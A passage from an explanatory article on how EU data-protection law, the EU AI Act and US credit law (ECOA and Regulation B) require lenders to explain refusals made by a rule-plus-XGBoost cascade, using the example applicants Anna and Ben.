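Anna's rule and the data it used come close to what the Court describes. A printout of XGBoost's trees clearly wouldn't be enough for Ben. But the Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. Telling Ben how a tested change to his data alters the result might therefore satisfy the law, even though XGBoost remains unreadable. A LIME explanation looks weaker, because it describes a substitute formula that the lender never applied.

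A lender can't refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally excluded access in such cases.

Adding a human reviewer may not take Ben's case outside these rules. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case, SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to an employee who nearly always follows XGBoost, although SCHUFA was about a score that one company supplied to another.

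### Explanation and logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act provides its own right to an explanation for most kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It could therefore matter most when a person makes the final decision with help from a model, a case the GDPR may not cover.

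If a cascade records which stage handled each case, the system's role is easy to explain. The lender can tell Ben that no rule matched his application and that XGBoost assessed it. But the cascade doesn't make the "main elements" of XGBoost's refusal any easier to state, and Article 86 doesn't specify whether an approximation is acceptable. In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for official guidelines on the article and wants companies to give explanations without waiting for a request.

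In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 isn't among the postponed rules, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk were postponed, so it is uncertain whether Ben could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

Systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is an open question whether raising a cascade's threshold, which alters neither model, would count as such a change.

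The logging duties are among the postponed rules. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months, with separate arrangements for financial institutions. A lender that already keeps the decision record described earlier would probably have little to add. However, Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to show which model in the system gave the answer, so a lender might be able to comply with a log that doesn't show the difference between Anna's refusal and Ben's.

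### Specific reasons under US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Zhong and colleagues quote a 2022 statement by Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, that this right is "not diminished simply because a company uses a complex algorithm". Chopra has since left, so lenders should check the bureau's current position, though the duty itself comes from the Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B.

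Under Regulation B, "you failed to reach the qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason. Telling Ben only that he matched no approval rule would probably be insufficient too, since that explains why his case was deferred, not why he was refused.

US law requires less than the GDPR ruling in one respect. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender must name the main factors but needn't explain how they counted against the applicant, so "missed payments" would be enough for Anna. SHAP's ranked list of factors fits this format well, but the factors must be the ones that actually led to the refusal, and the lender may be unable to show that for XGBoost. A narrowed reason would also be hard to defend under the commentary if it cited an age that played no part in the decision.

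The commentary covers one arrangement that resembles a cascade. Some lenders use a credit score to decide the clear cases and have an employee assess those in a "gray band" between approval and refusal. If the employee refuses the application, the lender must give reasons from both stages. By analogy, Ben's notice might have to include his low savings, which kept him from automatic approval, as well as the factors behind XGBoost's refusal. But the commentary describes a score followed by human judgement, and may not apply to one model followed by another.
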